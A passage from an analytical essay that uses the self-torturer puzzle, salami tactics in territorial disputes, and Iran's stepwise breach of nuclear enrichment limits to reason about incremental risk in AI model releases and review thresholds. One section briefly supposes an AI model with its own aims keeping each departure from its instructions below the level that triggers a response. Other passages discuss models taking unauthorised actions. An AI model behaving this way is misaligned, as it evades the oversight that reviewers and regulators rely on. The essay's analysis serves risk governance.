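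The intuition about Barry is harder to dismiss. Budolfson sharpens it by imagining someone who knows that he is at the best stopping point and will receive only one more offer. The standard theory implies that he should refuse, but many people would accept. This may be because going from step 10 to step 11 in the table reduces the net gain by only 0.05 units, so the feeling that one more step hardly matters is nearly right. But that feeling is a bad guide for anyone who will have it again next month, since going from step 10 to step 30 reduces the net gain by 20 units.

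Elson also explains what to do after going too far. A shepherd who wants to build a cairn by nightfall, but has left it too late, may as well go home, because half a cairn is no use to him. The self-torturer's case is different because another turn makes things worse however far he has gone. A developer that has passed its best stopping point is in the same position as the self-torturer, so the damage already done is no reason to continue.

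### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The difficulty is that if he plans to stop at 25, he will still prefer 26 when he gets there.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that the self-torturer should keep to his plan to stop at 25 because he would regret dropping it. In Bratman's view, if $10,000 is a good enough reason to move from 25 to 26, it will also be a good enough reason to move from 26 to 27, and the self-torturer can expect to slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for him to expect that. He could stop at 26, and if 26 is also acceptable, he has earned another $10,000. Similarly, people who browse the web when they have a memo to write usually stop in time without having planned the exact minute.

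For an organisation, much of this disagreement depends on what developers will do after exceeding their own limits. The exact limit matters little if they tend to stop soon afterwards, but Bratman's argument is strong if they tend to exceed the next limit too. A company with competitors and investors is probably under more pressure to continue than someone browsing the web.

It may therefore help to penalise continuing or make it impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a pension scheme that deducts savings automatically and penalises withdrawals, and of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. A developer could agree in advance to pay a penalty for exceeding its limit, or give an outside body the power to block a release.

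The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou thinks that the self-torturer's looped preferences can be perfectly rational. Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, calls it misleading to describe the case as a series of rational choices that leads to something worse than the starting point. Because his preferences form a loop, he will prefer some other setting to whichever one he chooses. But as Budolfson explains Andreou's later work, the self-torturer can still sort the settings into categories, such as terrible or fantastic, and it is irrational to end up in a poor category when a better one was available. He should therefore stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though he would prefer the next setting. Similarly, a developer could ask whether a model is good, tolerable or dangerous, and not only whether it is preferable to the last one.

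Budolfson doubts that this requires a new theory. The standard theory already explains the categories, because the fantastic settings are the ones close to the best setting. In practice, the self-torturer starts without ever having lived with serious pain or great wealth, so he doesn't know whether setting 15 is near the best one. He may not realise that he is in the fantastic range until he has passed most of it. Budolfson recommends that he keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best setting, and then stop.

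Whether this is good advice depends on how bad it is to go too far. Budolfson compares the case to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. A player who stays in earns $10,000 a day until the count reaches that number, and after that loses $100 a day. Going too far in this game brings only a small loss, which the player notices at once. The developer whose tests miss added harms below 3 could follow the same advice and reach step 30 by comparing each step only with the last. When mistakes are very harmful, slow to appear or irreversible, it makes more sense to stop early and give up some of the benefit.

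### Damage that accumulates and repeated gambles

So far each step has added some harm, but a series can also consist of steps that usually do no harm and occasionally cause a disaster. Tenenbaum and Raffman illustrate the difference with two hypotheses about smoking. On the first, every cigarette damages the lungs a little and the damage builds up. On the second, every cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation and otherwise does nothing.

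Suppose that each of 30 releases has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that all 30 go well is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 26%. At Anthropic's recent pace, 30 releases would take less than two and a half years. After 69 releases, at least one disaster is slightly more likely than not to have happened.

These figures alone do not show that the series is a mistake. Suppose each release brings 1 unit of benefit and a disaster would do 80 units of harm. The expected harm from each release is then 0.8 units, less than the benefit. If a disaster can happen only once, the expected harm from all 30 releases is about 21 units, compared with a benefit of 30. If a disaster would do 200 units of harm, the expected harm from even the first release is 2 units, so the developer should not have started. A developer can go wrong by treating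 1% as zero, the same rounding mistake as before.

Accumulating damage eventually gives a developer a reason to stop, because each step does more harm than the last. Independent gambles give no such reason, because after 29 safe releases the thirtieth is exactly as risky as the first. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the standard theory therefore leaves a smoker with stable preferences only two rational choices, to smoke at every opportunity or never to smoke, yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then give up. Similarly, a developer might cap its total risk at 10%, which would allow ten releases at 1% each but not 11. A defender of the standard theory can answer that once the first ten have gone well, their risk is in the past, and an eleventh would be no worse a bet than the first. The developer's best reply is probably that it was choosing a policy for the whole series rather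 than placing separate bets.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each release carried a 1% risk of disaster, about three-quarters of developers that made 30 releases would have had no disaster. They could easily conclude that their releases had been safe.

Real releases may involve both kinds of harm. Unauthorised actions that slowly erode customers' trust do cumulative damage, and a developer can track the total. A small chance that a model will shut down a hospital's network is a gamble, and a developer will learn little about it by counting past incidents until one happens.

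### Many agents who each do almost nothing

The self-torturer hurts only himself, but in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a case in which the harm falls on others and no single person seems responsible for it. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers inflicted severe pain on his own victim, say by turning a dial up a thousand notches. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up every victim's dial by one notch. The thousand victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

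It is hard to believe that the torturers have become harmless, since each still accounts for a thousand notches, now spread over a thousand people. Parfit argued that an act can harm someone imperceptibly. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects that Parfit treats pain as the typical kind of harm and assumes that "at least as bad as" is transitive, an assumption that the self-torturer's preferences call into question. But hidden differences also count against the torturers. If a thousand notches turn no pain into agony, at least some notches must change how a victim would describe the pain. A torturer who doesn't know which notches those are should expect to do an average share of the damage.

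Several AI developers could do harm in a similar way. Suppose each company's models post slightly more fake product reviews than they used to. Shoppers would not notice any one company's contribution, but after a while nobody could rely on reviews. Each company could truthfully say that reviews would be almost as unreliable without its models' posts.

Unlike the torturers, the developers may suffer from the result themselves, so each of them can lose by taking steps that are individually worthwhile. Suppose five developers take steps in turn. Each step brings 1 unit of benefit to the developer that takes it, while the total harm is again 0.05n², where n now counts everyone's steps and the five share the harm equally. The fiftieth step adds 4.95 units of harm, but the developer taking it bears only 0.99, so it goes ahead. The developer taking the fifty-first would bear 1.01, so they stop at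 fifty. Each developer has then taken ten steps, gained 10 units and suffered 25, which leaves it 15 units worse off than if nobody had started, even though all of them measured the harm correctly. If they had stopped after two steps each, each would have been 1 unit better off than if nobody had started.

A single developer can't bring about that better result by holding back. If one of the five stops after two steps, the next step is still worth taking for each of the others, and they will go on until the total reaches 50. One of Parfit's torturers, by contrast, can keep every victim's dial one notch lower by refusing to press the button, as long as nobody takes his place.

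The five developers could do better with a binding agreement, or by merging into one company that bore all the harm. But Andreou, writing about pollution, has pointed out that even a united group with no conflicts of interest can ruin its own environment through steps that each have a negligible effect. If the merged company compared each step only with the one before, using tests that missed added harms below 3, it would still go on to step 30.

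## What changes when an opponent chooses the size of the steps?

The self-torturer's dial moves one notch at a time because the device works that way, and nobody is adjusting the notches to keep him turning it. With salami tactics, an opponent chooses steps small enough that the other side never finds one worth resisting.

### From Hungarian politics to nuclear strategy

The political scientist Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the term to at least the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of the Hungarian Communists, claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The rivals went along each time, presumably because losing a few more colleagues seemed better than an open fight, and by 1949 Hungary was a one-party state.

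In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling jokes that a child must have invented salami tactics. Parents tell a child not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. He is not yet "in" the water. If they allow that, he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, at first no deeper. When he does go deeper, he argues that he keeps coming back, so it all averages out. Soon the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

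A child told not to go in the water exploits the vagueness of "in", much as the heap paradox exploits the vagueness of "heap". But he also watches his parents and decides how far to go next based on how they last reacted. A clearer rule, such as "keep your feet dry", would help only if his parents were willing to enforce it even when he had only wet a toe.

Schelling thinks governments are in a similar position. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every country will ignore some level of trespass, and usually nobody knows exactly what that level is. A challenger can find out by trespassing slightly. If the other side objects, the challenger calls it an accident. If not, the challenger has set a precedent and can go a little further.

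Maass defines salami tactics more narrowly, as the repeated use of small faits accomplis against a rival. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or try to reverse it. This shifts the burden of starting a fight to the defender. A challenger has to worry about provoking a war before it occupies an island, but once its troops are there, the defender has to decide whether to start one.

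### The arithmetic of slicing

Suppose a defender has something worth 100. A challenger takes slices worth 10 each, and the defender loses 20 each time it resists. Resisting over one slice means losing 20 to save 10, so the defender does better to let it go. The same is true of the next slice, and after ten slices the defender has lost everything. If the challenger had tried to take all 100 at once, the defender would have resisted, because it would have lost only 20 to keep 100.

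These concessions are consistent with the earlier point that a series of gains on a single scale can't add up to a loss, because each concession is itself a loss of 10, which the defender accepts to avoid a loss of 20.

Whether the defender should give in depends on what a refusal achieves. If it saves only the slice in question, keeping everything takes ten refusals and costs 200, so the defender is right to give in. If one refusal ends the slicing for good, the defender should refuse immediately, because each concession leaves less to save. After eight concessions, the remaining 20 is worth no more than the cost of defending it.

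In Maass's formula, the defender gives in if r > v(i + x), where r is the cost of resisting, v is the chance that resisting works, i is the value of the slice and x is the further losses the defender expects if it does nothing. In the example, r is 20 and i is 10.

| Chance that resisting works | Further losses expected | Expected saving | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 100 | Resist |
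| 50% | 90 | 50 | Resist |
| 15% | 90 | 15 | Give in |
| 100% | 5 | 15 | Give in |

The last two rows show the conditions a clever challenger will try to create. It can make each slice hard to take back, for example by fortifying it, so that even a defender who expects to lose everything sees little point in resisting. It can also persuade the defender that the current slice is the last.

The challenger can also respond to a better defence by taking smaller slices. If the defender finds a way to lose only 5 by resisting, instead of 20, slices of 10 will no longer work, but slices of 4 will. The challenger then needs 25 slices instead of 10. The extra time may be valuable to the defender, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the slices had been fixed at 10, the same improvement would have made the first one worth resisting.

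### Why a defender who sees it coming may still give way

The political scientist James Fearon (1996) showed in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* that even a defender with perfect foresight may lose everything in this way. In his model, two states divide a territory. In each period (say, a year), the challenger sets a new border, and the defender either accepts it or starts a war that one side will win outright. Land brings military strength, so a state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held the year before. Both states know all this and can work out what will follow.

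In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. Suppose each state starts with half the land, holding all of it for a year is worth 1, and both states value each year at 90% of the year before. Holding all the land forever is then worth 10. War would reduce the defender's payoff by 2.

If the defender fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning 10 and loses 2 in the fighting, so fighting is worth 3. Suppose it gives up 2% of the land and fights next year. It keeps 48% of the land this year, which is worth 0.48. Fighting next year gives it a 48% chance of winning 10, minus the same loss of 2. That is worth 2.8 next year, or 2.52 at this year's value, so the total is again 3. The defender therefore gains nothing by fighting over 2%, but it would fight over anything more, so the challenger takes exactly 2%. The following year, the same calculation applies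 to the next 2%.

After 15 years, the challenger holds 80% of the land. The defender now has a 20% chance of winning 10, which just covers the cost of a war. From then on, it would rather give up its remaining land ("go out of business", as Fearon puts it) than fight.

The defender cannot rely on any promise the challenger makes. If the challenger could commit itself to the original border, the defender would keep a half worth 5. Without that commitment, the defender gets only 3, the same as if it had gone to war at the start. The challenger gains the other 2 because the defender wants to avoid the losses of war.

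Patience makes the defender harder to exploit. If both states value next year 95% as much as this year, the slices shrink from 2% of the land to 0.5%. A costlier war makes the slices larger. Doubling the defender's cost to 4 would double the original slices to 4%.

Slicing can also stop on its own. Suppose that each extra percentage point of land raises a state's chance of winning by only a fifth of a point. The challenger then stops at 75% of the land. The defender still has a 45% chance in a war, so fighting is worth 4.5 minus 2, or 2.5. Keeping its remaining quarter for ever is also worth 2.5, so it would fight over any further slice. But if land adds to strength more steeply than in the simplest version, a state that starts well ahead will take all or nearly all of the other's territory. How far concessions go depends heavily on how much each one weakens the defender.

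### How states have taken territory

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, used new data on all land grabs from 1918 to 2016. States seized territory by fait accompli 112 times in that period, while only 13 publicly declared threats led another state to hand over territory.

The comparison leaves out private threats. It also counts gains but not failed threats, so it doesn't show whether a state that wants land is more likely to succeed by seizing it or by making a threat. A land grab also isn't necessarily part of a series. A state that takes one island and wants nothing more has carried out a fait accompli but hasn't used salami tactics.

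According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which introduces Altman's book *Taking Territory*, states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war.

Maass examines two actual sequences of seizures. In 1810, US President James Madison sent an agent to stir up revolt in Spanish West Florida. Rebels captured the fort at Baton Rouge, and Madison annexed the area a month later. US forces took Mobile in 1813 without a fight. In 1818, General Andrew Jackson entered Florida on a campaign against the Seminole people and seized every remaining Spanish fort except one. President James Monroe claimed that Jackson had acted without authority, but his government used the seizures as leverage, and Spain agreed to cede Florida in 1819.

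Spain's position resembled the third row of the table. Spain was losing control of its Latin American colonies, could not afford a war and had no realistic way to get the forts back. In return for Florida, it got a firm border between the United States and Spanish Mexico. Six years later, the US government was trying to persuade newly independent Mexico to move that border.

Maass's other case is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. In 2008, Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war, and its troops later became notorious locally for extending border fences at night. In 2014, soldiers in unmarked uniforms took control of Crimea. President Vladimir Putin suggested that they were local self-defence groups who might have bought their uniforms in shops, but later admitted that Russian servicemen had been involved.

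The United States ruled out a military response both times, but in 2014 it and the European Union imposed sanctions. Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. In Maass's model, a challenger that expects punishment may still go ahead if it thinks the gain outweighs the punishment and expects to keep the gain.

Maass chose these cases because they fit his definition closely, and in both the challenger kept what it had taken. They show how slicing can work, but not how often it works. He leaves cases in which states did not try slicing to future research.

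### When slicing fails

A challenger can misjudge how much the defender will tolerate. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to bring in the United States. He also thinks the Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba bit by bit without realising that American patience was limited, until the missile crisis of 1962. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, from the US Army War College Press, reports that faits accomplis have been the most common way of trying to take territory since 1945, even though they frequently lead to armed conflict.

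Success can also make the next slice harder to take. Maass notes that the more often and more brazenly a state seizes things, the more its rival will suspect that it will never be satisfied. In his formula, x rises until resisting is the better choice. The challenger may also stop limiting itself to small slices. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a few months after Maass's article appeared, and met the kind of resistance that slicing is meant to avoid.

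In Fearon's model, the states avoid war because the challenger can always find a slice of territory small enough for the defender to accept. There may be no such slice if the land beyond a river or mountain range would give the challenger a sudden military advantage. The defender may then prefer to fight before the challenger crosses it.

### What a defender can do

One remedy is a tripwire, an arrangement that makes it very hard for the defender to ignore even a small attack. Schelling's example is the Allied garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. The Soviet Union never invaded the city, although the garrison's 12,000 troops could not have held off the Soviet army. If those troops had been killed, the United States could hardly have stayed out of the fight.

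A tripwire protects only what lies behind it. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers were able to decide that their commitments did not oblige them to knock it down, and Schelling thinks the Soviet Union probably expected this. A challenger can also apply pressure without setting off the tripwire. For example, cutting off a city's supplies does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no obvious moment to respond.

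Defenders can also commit to holding a conspicuous boundary, such as a coastline or a well-marked border, where both sides can tell whether someone has crossed. This makes it harder to present a violation as more of the same. But it leaves the challenger free to take everything up to the line, and many disputes have no natural line. Altman's thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted islands awkwardly placed between two countries or places where the border was ambiguous, and that these seizures were more likely to succeed without provoking a war. When a dispute has no natural line, negotiators may have to invent one, as they did with the numerical limits on Iran's uranium enrichment, and developers who want limits for AI models face the same task.

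The defender can also respond to the pattern instead of the single slice. In the example with a stake of 100, it could announce that it will treat the third slice as an attack on the whole. The announcement may not be convincing, because when the third slice comes, resisting will still mean a loss of 20 to protect something worth only 10. The defender also has to show that the slices belong together, and Madison blamed private adventurers and Putin blamed local residents to make that harder. The defender may also be wrong about the pattern. Maass lists several reasons why rivals tend to overestimate each other's ambitions, including a habit of seeing hostile intent when the other side is responding to circumstances.

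A defender with several challengers may be unable to resist all of them. Treisman (2004) argues that fighting one challenger can improve a state's reputation but use up the resources it needs to deter the others. Giving in to one may then be the better policy, which he calls "rational appeasement". If even determined states would give in under those conditions, onlookers have no reason to see giving in as a sign of weakness.

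Schelling suggests reacting strongly now and then, at random, when no reliable tripwire is available. Suppose that a reaction takes back the slice and makes the challenger lose a further 40. If the defender reacts to one slice in five, the challenger has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, so on average it gains nothing. The defender loses an average of only 4 per slice, compared with 20 if it resisted every one. However, some of these reactions will be to real accidents, and a nuclear power that overreacts at random is dangerous to everyone. Random inspections are a milder use of the same idea and would suit a regulator better.

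Maass prefers to make slices harder to take, by fortifying likely targets and detecting intrusions quickly. The challenger then has to start a real fight to get anything. But he admits that challengers tend to target places that matter little to the defender, and the defender is least willing to pay to fortify those.

### Who is slicing in the case of AI?

Threats and tripwires are useful only if there is someone to deter. If AI models misbehave slightly more with each release, there may be no such person. The increase could be a side effect of developers making models more capable and releasing each one when it is ready. That would not be salami tactics by Maass's definition, which requires a rival and deliberate faits accomplis. Better measurement would then help more than a show of resolve.

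A developer could, however, use salami tactics against a regulator. Customers start to rely on a new model soon after its release, so ordering its withdrawal becomes harder with time. Fearon's argument may apply here too, since each release could bring the developer more money and more users who would object to a ban, weakening the regulator's position when the next model arrives.

Competition can produce a similar series of small steps even when no company plans to outwit a regulator, as with the five developers whose steps left them all worse off. If companies keep tolerating slightly more misbehaviour to release a more useful model first, each takes steps only as large as it needs to get ahead. A regulator would misunderstand these companies if it assumed they were scheming against it.

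In theory, a model with aims of its own could also keep each departure from its instructions too small to provoke a response.

A test that reacts only above a fixed level lets small steps through and stops large ones, even if nobody intends it. Suppose that half of a developer's candidate models would each raise the rate of unauthorised actions by one percentage point, and the other half by five. A review rejects any candidate that raises the rate by more than two points, so the developer releases only the one-point candidates. After 20 such releases, the rate is 20 points higher. The review produced this pattern by removing all the large steps, but the record looks the same as if an opponent had kept every step below the limit.

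This happens only if the candidates that pass tend to be worse than their predecessors. If falls of one and five points were as common as rises of one and five, the same review would lower the rate over time, because it would block the large rises and let the large falls through.

Repairs can have a similar effect. Suppose every candidate would at first raise the rate by five points, and engineers work on each one only until it passes the review at two points. After ten releases, the rate is 20 points higher. If reviewers lowered the limit to one point, the engineers would keep working until they reached one point. The steps would shrink to fit the limit, just as they would if the developer were slicing on purpose, so an outsider could not tell from the rates alone whether the slicing was deliberate.

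## How have numerical limits in arms control held up against small steps?

The best-documented recent test of numerical limits in arms control is Iran's July 2015 agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It later exceeded those limits one step at a time, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured how far it had gone.

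### What the 2015 agreement allowed

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the type of atom that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges enrich uranium, which means raising that share, by spinning it as a gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb makers want about 90%. The same machines can produce both, and no physical threshold separates a civilian programme from a military one.

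The negotiators had to choose where to set the limits. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into centrifuges, which contains 202.8 kg of uranium. For ten years, it could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, to enrich uranium at Natanz, its main plant. It also agreed not to enrich uranium for 15 years at Fordow, its second plant, which is built into a mountain.

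### How Iran went past the limits

The United States left the agreement on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions on Iran's oil exports and banks, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran kept to them for another year. At the end of May 2019, the IAEA (2019) still reported no enrichment above 3.67% and no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz.

By then, Iran had announced that it would stop observing the stockpile limit. According to the news site SpaceWar, Iran threatened to abandon further commitments unless the remaining partners helped it get around the US sanctions. It therefore wanted those partners to notice each step, whereas a government using salami tactics usually hopes its rival will ignore each one.

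On 1 July 2019, inspectors found that Iran had 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, 2.2 kg over the nuclear deal's limit, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019). Iran's foreign minister confirmed the breach the same day. Sputnik's *Iran's FM Confirms Tehran Has Breached Nuclear Deal* (2019) quotes his ministry's spokesman calling the steps "reversible" and urging Europe to do more to save the agreement. A week later, the IAEA verified that Iran was enriching uranium above the deal's 3.67% limit, and Iran said the level was about 4.5%.

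The European governments objected but tried to preserve the agreement. In January 2020, Iran said it would no longer observe any of the operational limits. France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened the agreement's formal dispute procedure but did not take the next step, which could have restored UN sanctions. By June, Iran had 1,571 kg of enriched uranium, nearly eight times the limit, though the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues to Stockpile Uranium* notes that Iran had not curtailed inspections. When the United States tried to restore the UN sanctions itself that August, most Security Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement.

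In December 2020, after assassins killed a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20%. Iran cited the law in its letter notifying inspectors, which is quoted in IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021). Production began on 4 January 2021. The US State Department called it "nuclear extortion", as SpaceWar reported, while Iran promised to reverse its measures if everyone else complied fully. On 23 February, Iran also ended the additional inspections it had accepted in 2015.

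On 17 April, the IAEA verified that Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%. Iran had given notice four days earlier, shortly after an act of sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The European governments said that Iran had no credible civilian need for uranium enriched to that level, but continued talks on reviving the agreement. Those talks failed the following year.

Iran took another large step without raising the enrichment percentage. In December 2024, it began feeding 20% uranium, instead of 5%, into the centrifuges at Fordow that were making 60% uranium. Output there rose to more than 34 kg a month, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew from 274.8 kg in February 2025 to 408.6 kg in mid-May. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kg on 13 June, the day Israel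 began bombing Iran's nuclear sites.

### Why the steps were unequal

Centrifuges remove most of the unwanted atoms at low levels of enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are only 26, and at 20% there are four. The changes in percentage are therefore a poor measure of the work the centrifuges had to do at each step, although by that measure the move from 3.67% to 4.5% was tiny, the move to 20% was large and the move to 60% was larger still.

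Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. The table shows how much of the work for one bomb is complete at each level, how much uranium a country would need at that level, and how long it would take to finish enriching it to 90%. The figures rest on three assumptions: a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium-235 (the amount the IAEA uses for planning), the waste always contains 0.3% uranium-235, and the permitted centrifuges can do 4,300 units of work a year.

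| Enrichment level | Share of work complete | Uranium needed for one bomb | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0% | 6,060 kg | 15 months |
| 3.67% | 64% | 740 kg | 5 months |
| 4.5% | 69% | 590 kg | 5 months |
| 20% | 90% | 130 kg | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 98% | 42 kg | 11 days |

Nearly two-thirds of the centrifuge work needed to reach 90% lies below the agreement's limit. Going from 4.5% to 20% takes about 21% of the work, but going from 20% to 60% takes only about 7%, though it covers more than twice as many percentage points. Going from 60% to 90% takes about 2%. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. Robert Goldston, a Princeton professor quoted in the Associated Press's *What we know about Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026), says Iran had already done 99% of the centrifuge work on its 60% uranium and may have had enough for about nine bombs.

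Uranium enriched to 3.67% is still much less dangerous than uranium enriched to 60%. Most of the enrichment work may be done, but a country needs about 18 times as much of the 3.67% material to make a bomb, which is why the agreement limited the stockpile as well as the enrichment level. The permitted 202.8 kg was a little over a quarter of what one bomb would require.

### Breakout time

The negotiators judged the limits together by breakout time, an estimate of how long a country would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it put all its centrifuges to work. Iran could have started with the stock the agreement permitted and enriched natural uranium for the rest. On the assumptions in the table, that would take 4,415 units of work, or just over the year that negotiators had set as their target. US officials had put Iran's breakout time before the agreement at two to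 three months.

A stricter limit on one quantity can also make up for a looser limit on another. If the agreement had let Iran keep 740 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the negotiators would have had to cut the number of centrifuges from 5,060 to about 2,260 to keep breakout time at one year.

On the same assumptions, the first breach, of 2.2 kg, shortened breakout time by less than a day. Enriching the whole stock of 205 kg to 4.5% would have shortened it by about four more weeks. Neither change would have given a government much reason to risk a war, but such changes kept adding up. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days.

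Critics point out that breakout time covers only producing the uranium. A country then has to turn the gas into metal, shape it and build a device that will detonate it, which could take months or more than a year. Kahl's 12 days therefore did not include all the time needed to make a usable bomb. Breakout time also doesn't measure whether a country intends to make one. In early 2025, US intelligence agencies were still saying that Iran was not building a bomb.

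Another objection is that a government is unlikely to race for a bomb at an inspected site when it could build a secret plant, which calculations based on known centrifuges would miss. Iran had declared neither Natanz nor Fordow when outsiders exposed them in 2002 and 2009. In June 2025, it declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. More than a year later, inspectors still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

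Breakout time also becomes less informative as it gets shorter. Iran would already have had enough for one bomb with 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, so increasing the stock to 440.9 kg barely changed its breakout time, even though it greatly increased the number of bombs Iran could have built.

### What follows detection?

In 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* called *After Detection—What?* Governments were arguing about how to detect violations of arms agreements. Iklé argued that detection would not deter a country unless it expected to lose more from the response than it gained from the violation. He doubted that democracies would respond firmly, because the violator would dispute the evidence and voters might not want to pay for new weapons or risk a confrontation.

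Iran's breach in 2019 was easy to detect, since inspectors measured an excess of 2.2 kg and Iran admitted it, but it was hard to respond to. The United States had already imposed its harshest economic sanctions while Iran was complying, so it had less left to threaten. The Europeans could restore UN sanctions, but doing so over 2.2 kg would probably have destroyed the agreement they were trying to save, and they had few milder penalties.

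In 1988, the US arms negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard sensibly excludes trivial breaches, such as a miscounted crate or 2.2 kg of low-enriched uranium, but a country could exploit it by committing only trivial ones. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

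Whether detection comes "in time" depends on the response. A year's warning leaves time for negotiations and sanctions, but eleven days leaves time for little except military force, and only if leaders decide quickly. Iran's steps therefore reduced the possible responses, even while inspectors could still see its uranium.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities, rather than for its enrichment levels. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended inspections at those plants, so nobody outside Iran could establish what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60%.

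In September 2025, the Europeans restored UN sanctions, and Iran signed a new inspection agreement in Cairo but cancelled it in November. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). Inspectors still could not visit the bombed sites in November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says monitoring talks cannot go ahead while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

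### One large breach at Krasnoyarsk

An earlier case shows that governments can respond slowly for reasons other than small steps. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland might help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983, US satellites spotted an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

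The Soviet Union could not hide the building or present it as a slight expansion of something it already had. It claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. US officials accused it of a violation and later refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1987, members of the US Congress visited the site and found the radar unfinished. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle it in September 1989, and its foreign minister publicly admitted the violation a month later, more than six years after the discovery.

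The delay did little military harm because the radar never came into operation. By Nitze's standard, the United States had detected it in plenty of time. Iran's stock of 60% uranium, by contrast, grew by almost half in the three months to May 2025, so a six-year dispute there would have been much more dangerous.

### What the numbers could and could not do

With a numerical limit, Iran and the inspectors avoided the kind of argument that the Soviet and US governments had about the radar's purpose. But they could agree on the number only because they had also agreed on what to count. The 205.0 kg that inspectors found in July 2019 included 6.2 kg in liquid and solid scrap. If the rules had excluded scrap, Iran would still have been about 4 kg under the limit.

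The limits depended on the bargain behind them. Inspectors could check Iran's side to a tenth of a kilogram, but the agreement had no comparable way to make the United States keep its promise of sanctions relief. Once the United States had left, Iran could argue that it was responding to a breach and had not committed one itself. Valid or not, that argument made a united response harder.

Iran could only partly keep its promise to reverse its steps. It could dilute its enriched uranium, and a US–Iranian memorandum of June 2026 called for at least that, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But its engineers would keep what they had learned about running faster centrifuges, and inspectors could not recover the records of centrifuge production that they had missed since 2021.

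Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (November 2026) cited an unconfirmed report that mediators had proposed limiting Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67% again. Inspectors could check new production against that limit if Iran let them back in, but they would first have to find the uranium Iran has already enriched to 60%.

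## How does the law draw lines, and how does it treat conduct cut into pieces?

The negotiators who capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% could have chosen 3.5% or 4% with much the same result. Legislators often set limits like this, and judges have long had to answer the complaint that a case just over the line hardly differs from one just under it. Both have also had to deal with people who stay under a limit by splitting their conduct into smaller pieces.

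### Why a line can be reasonable when its exact place is arbitrary

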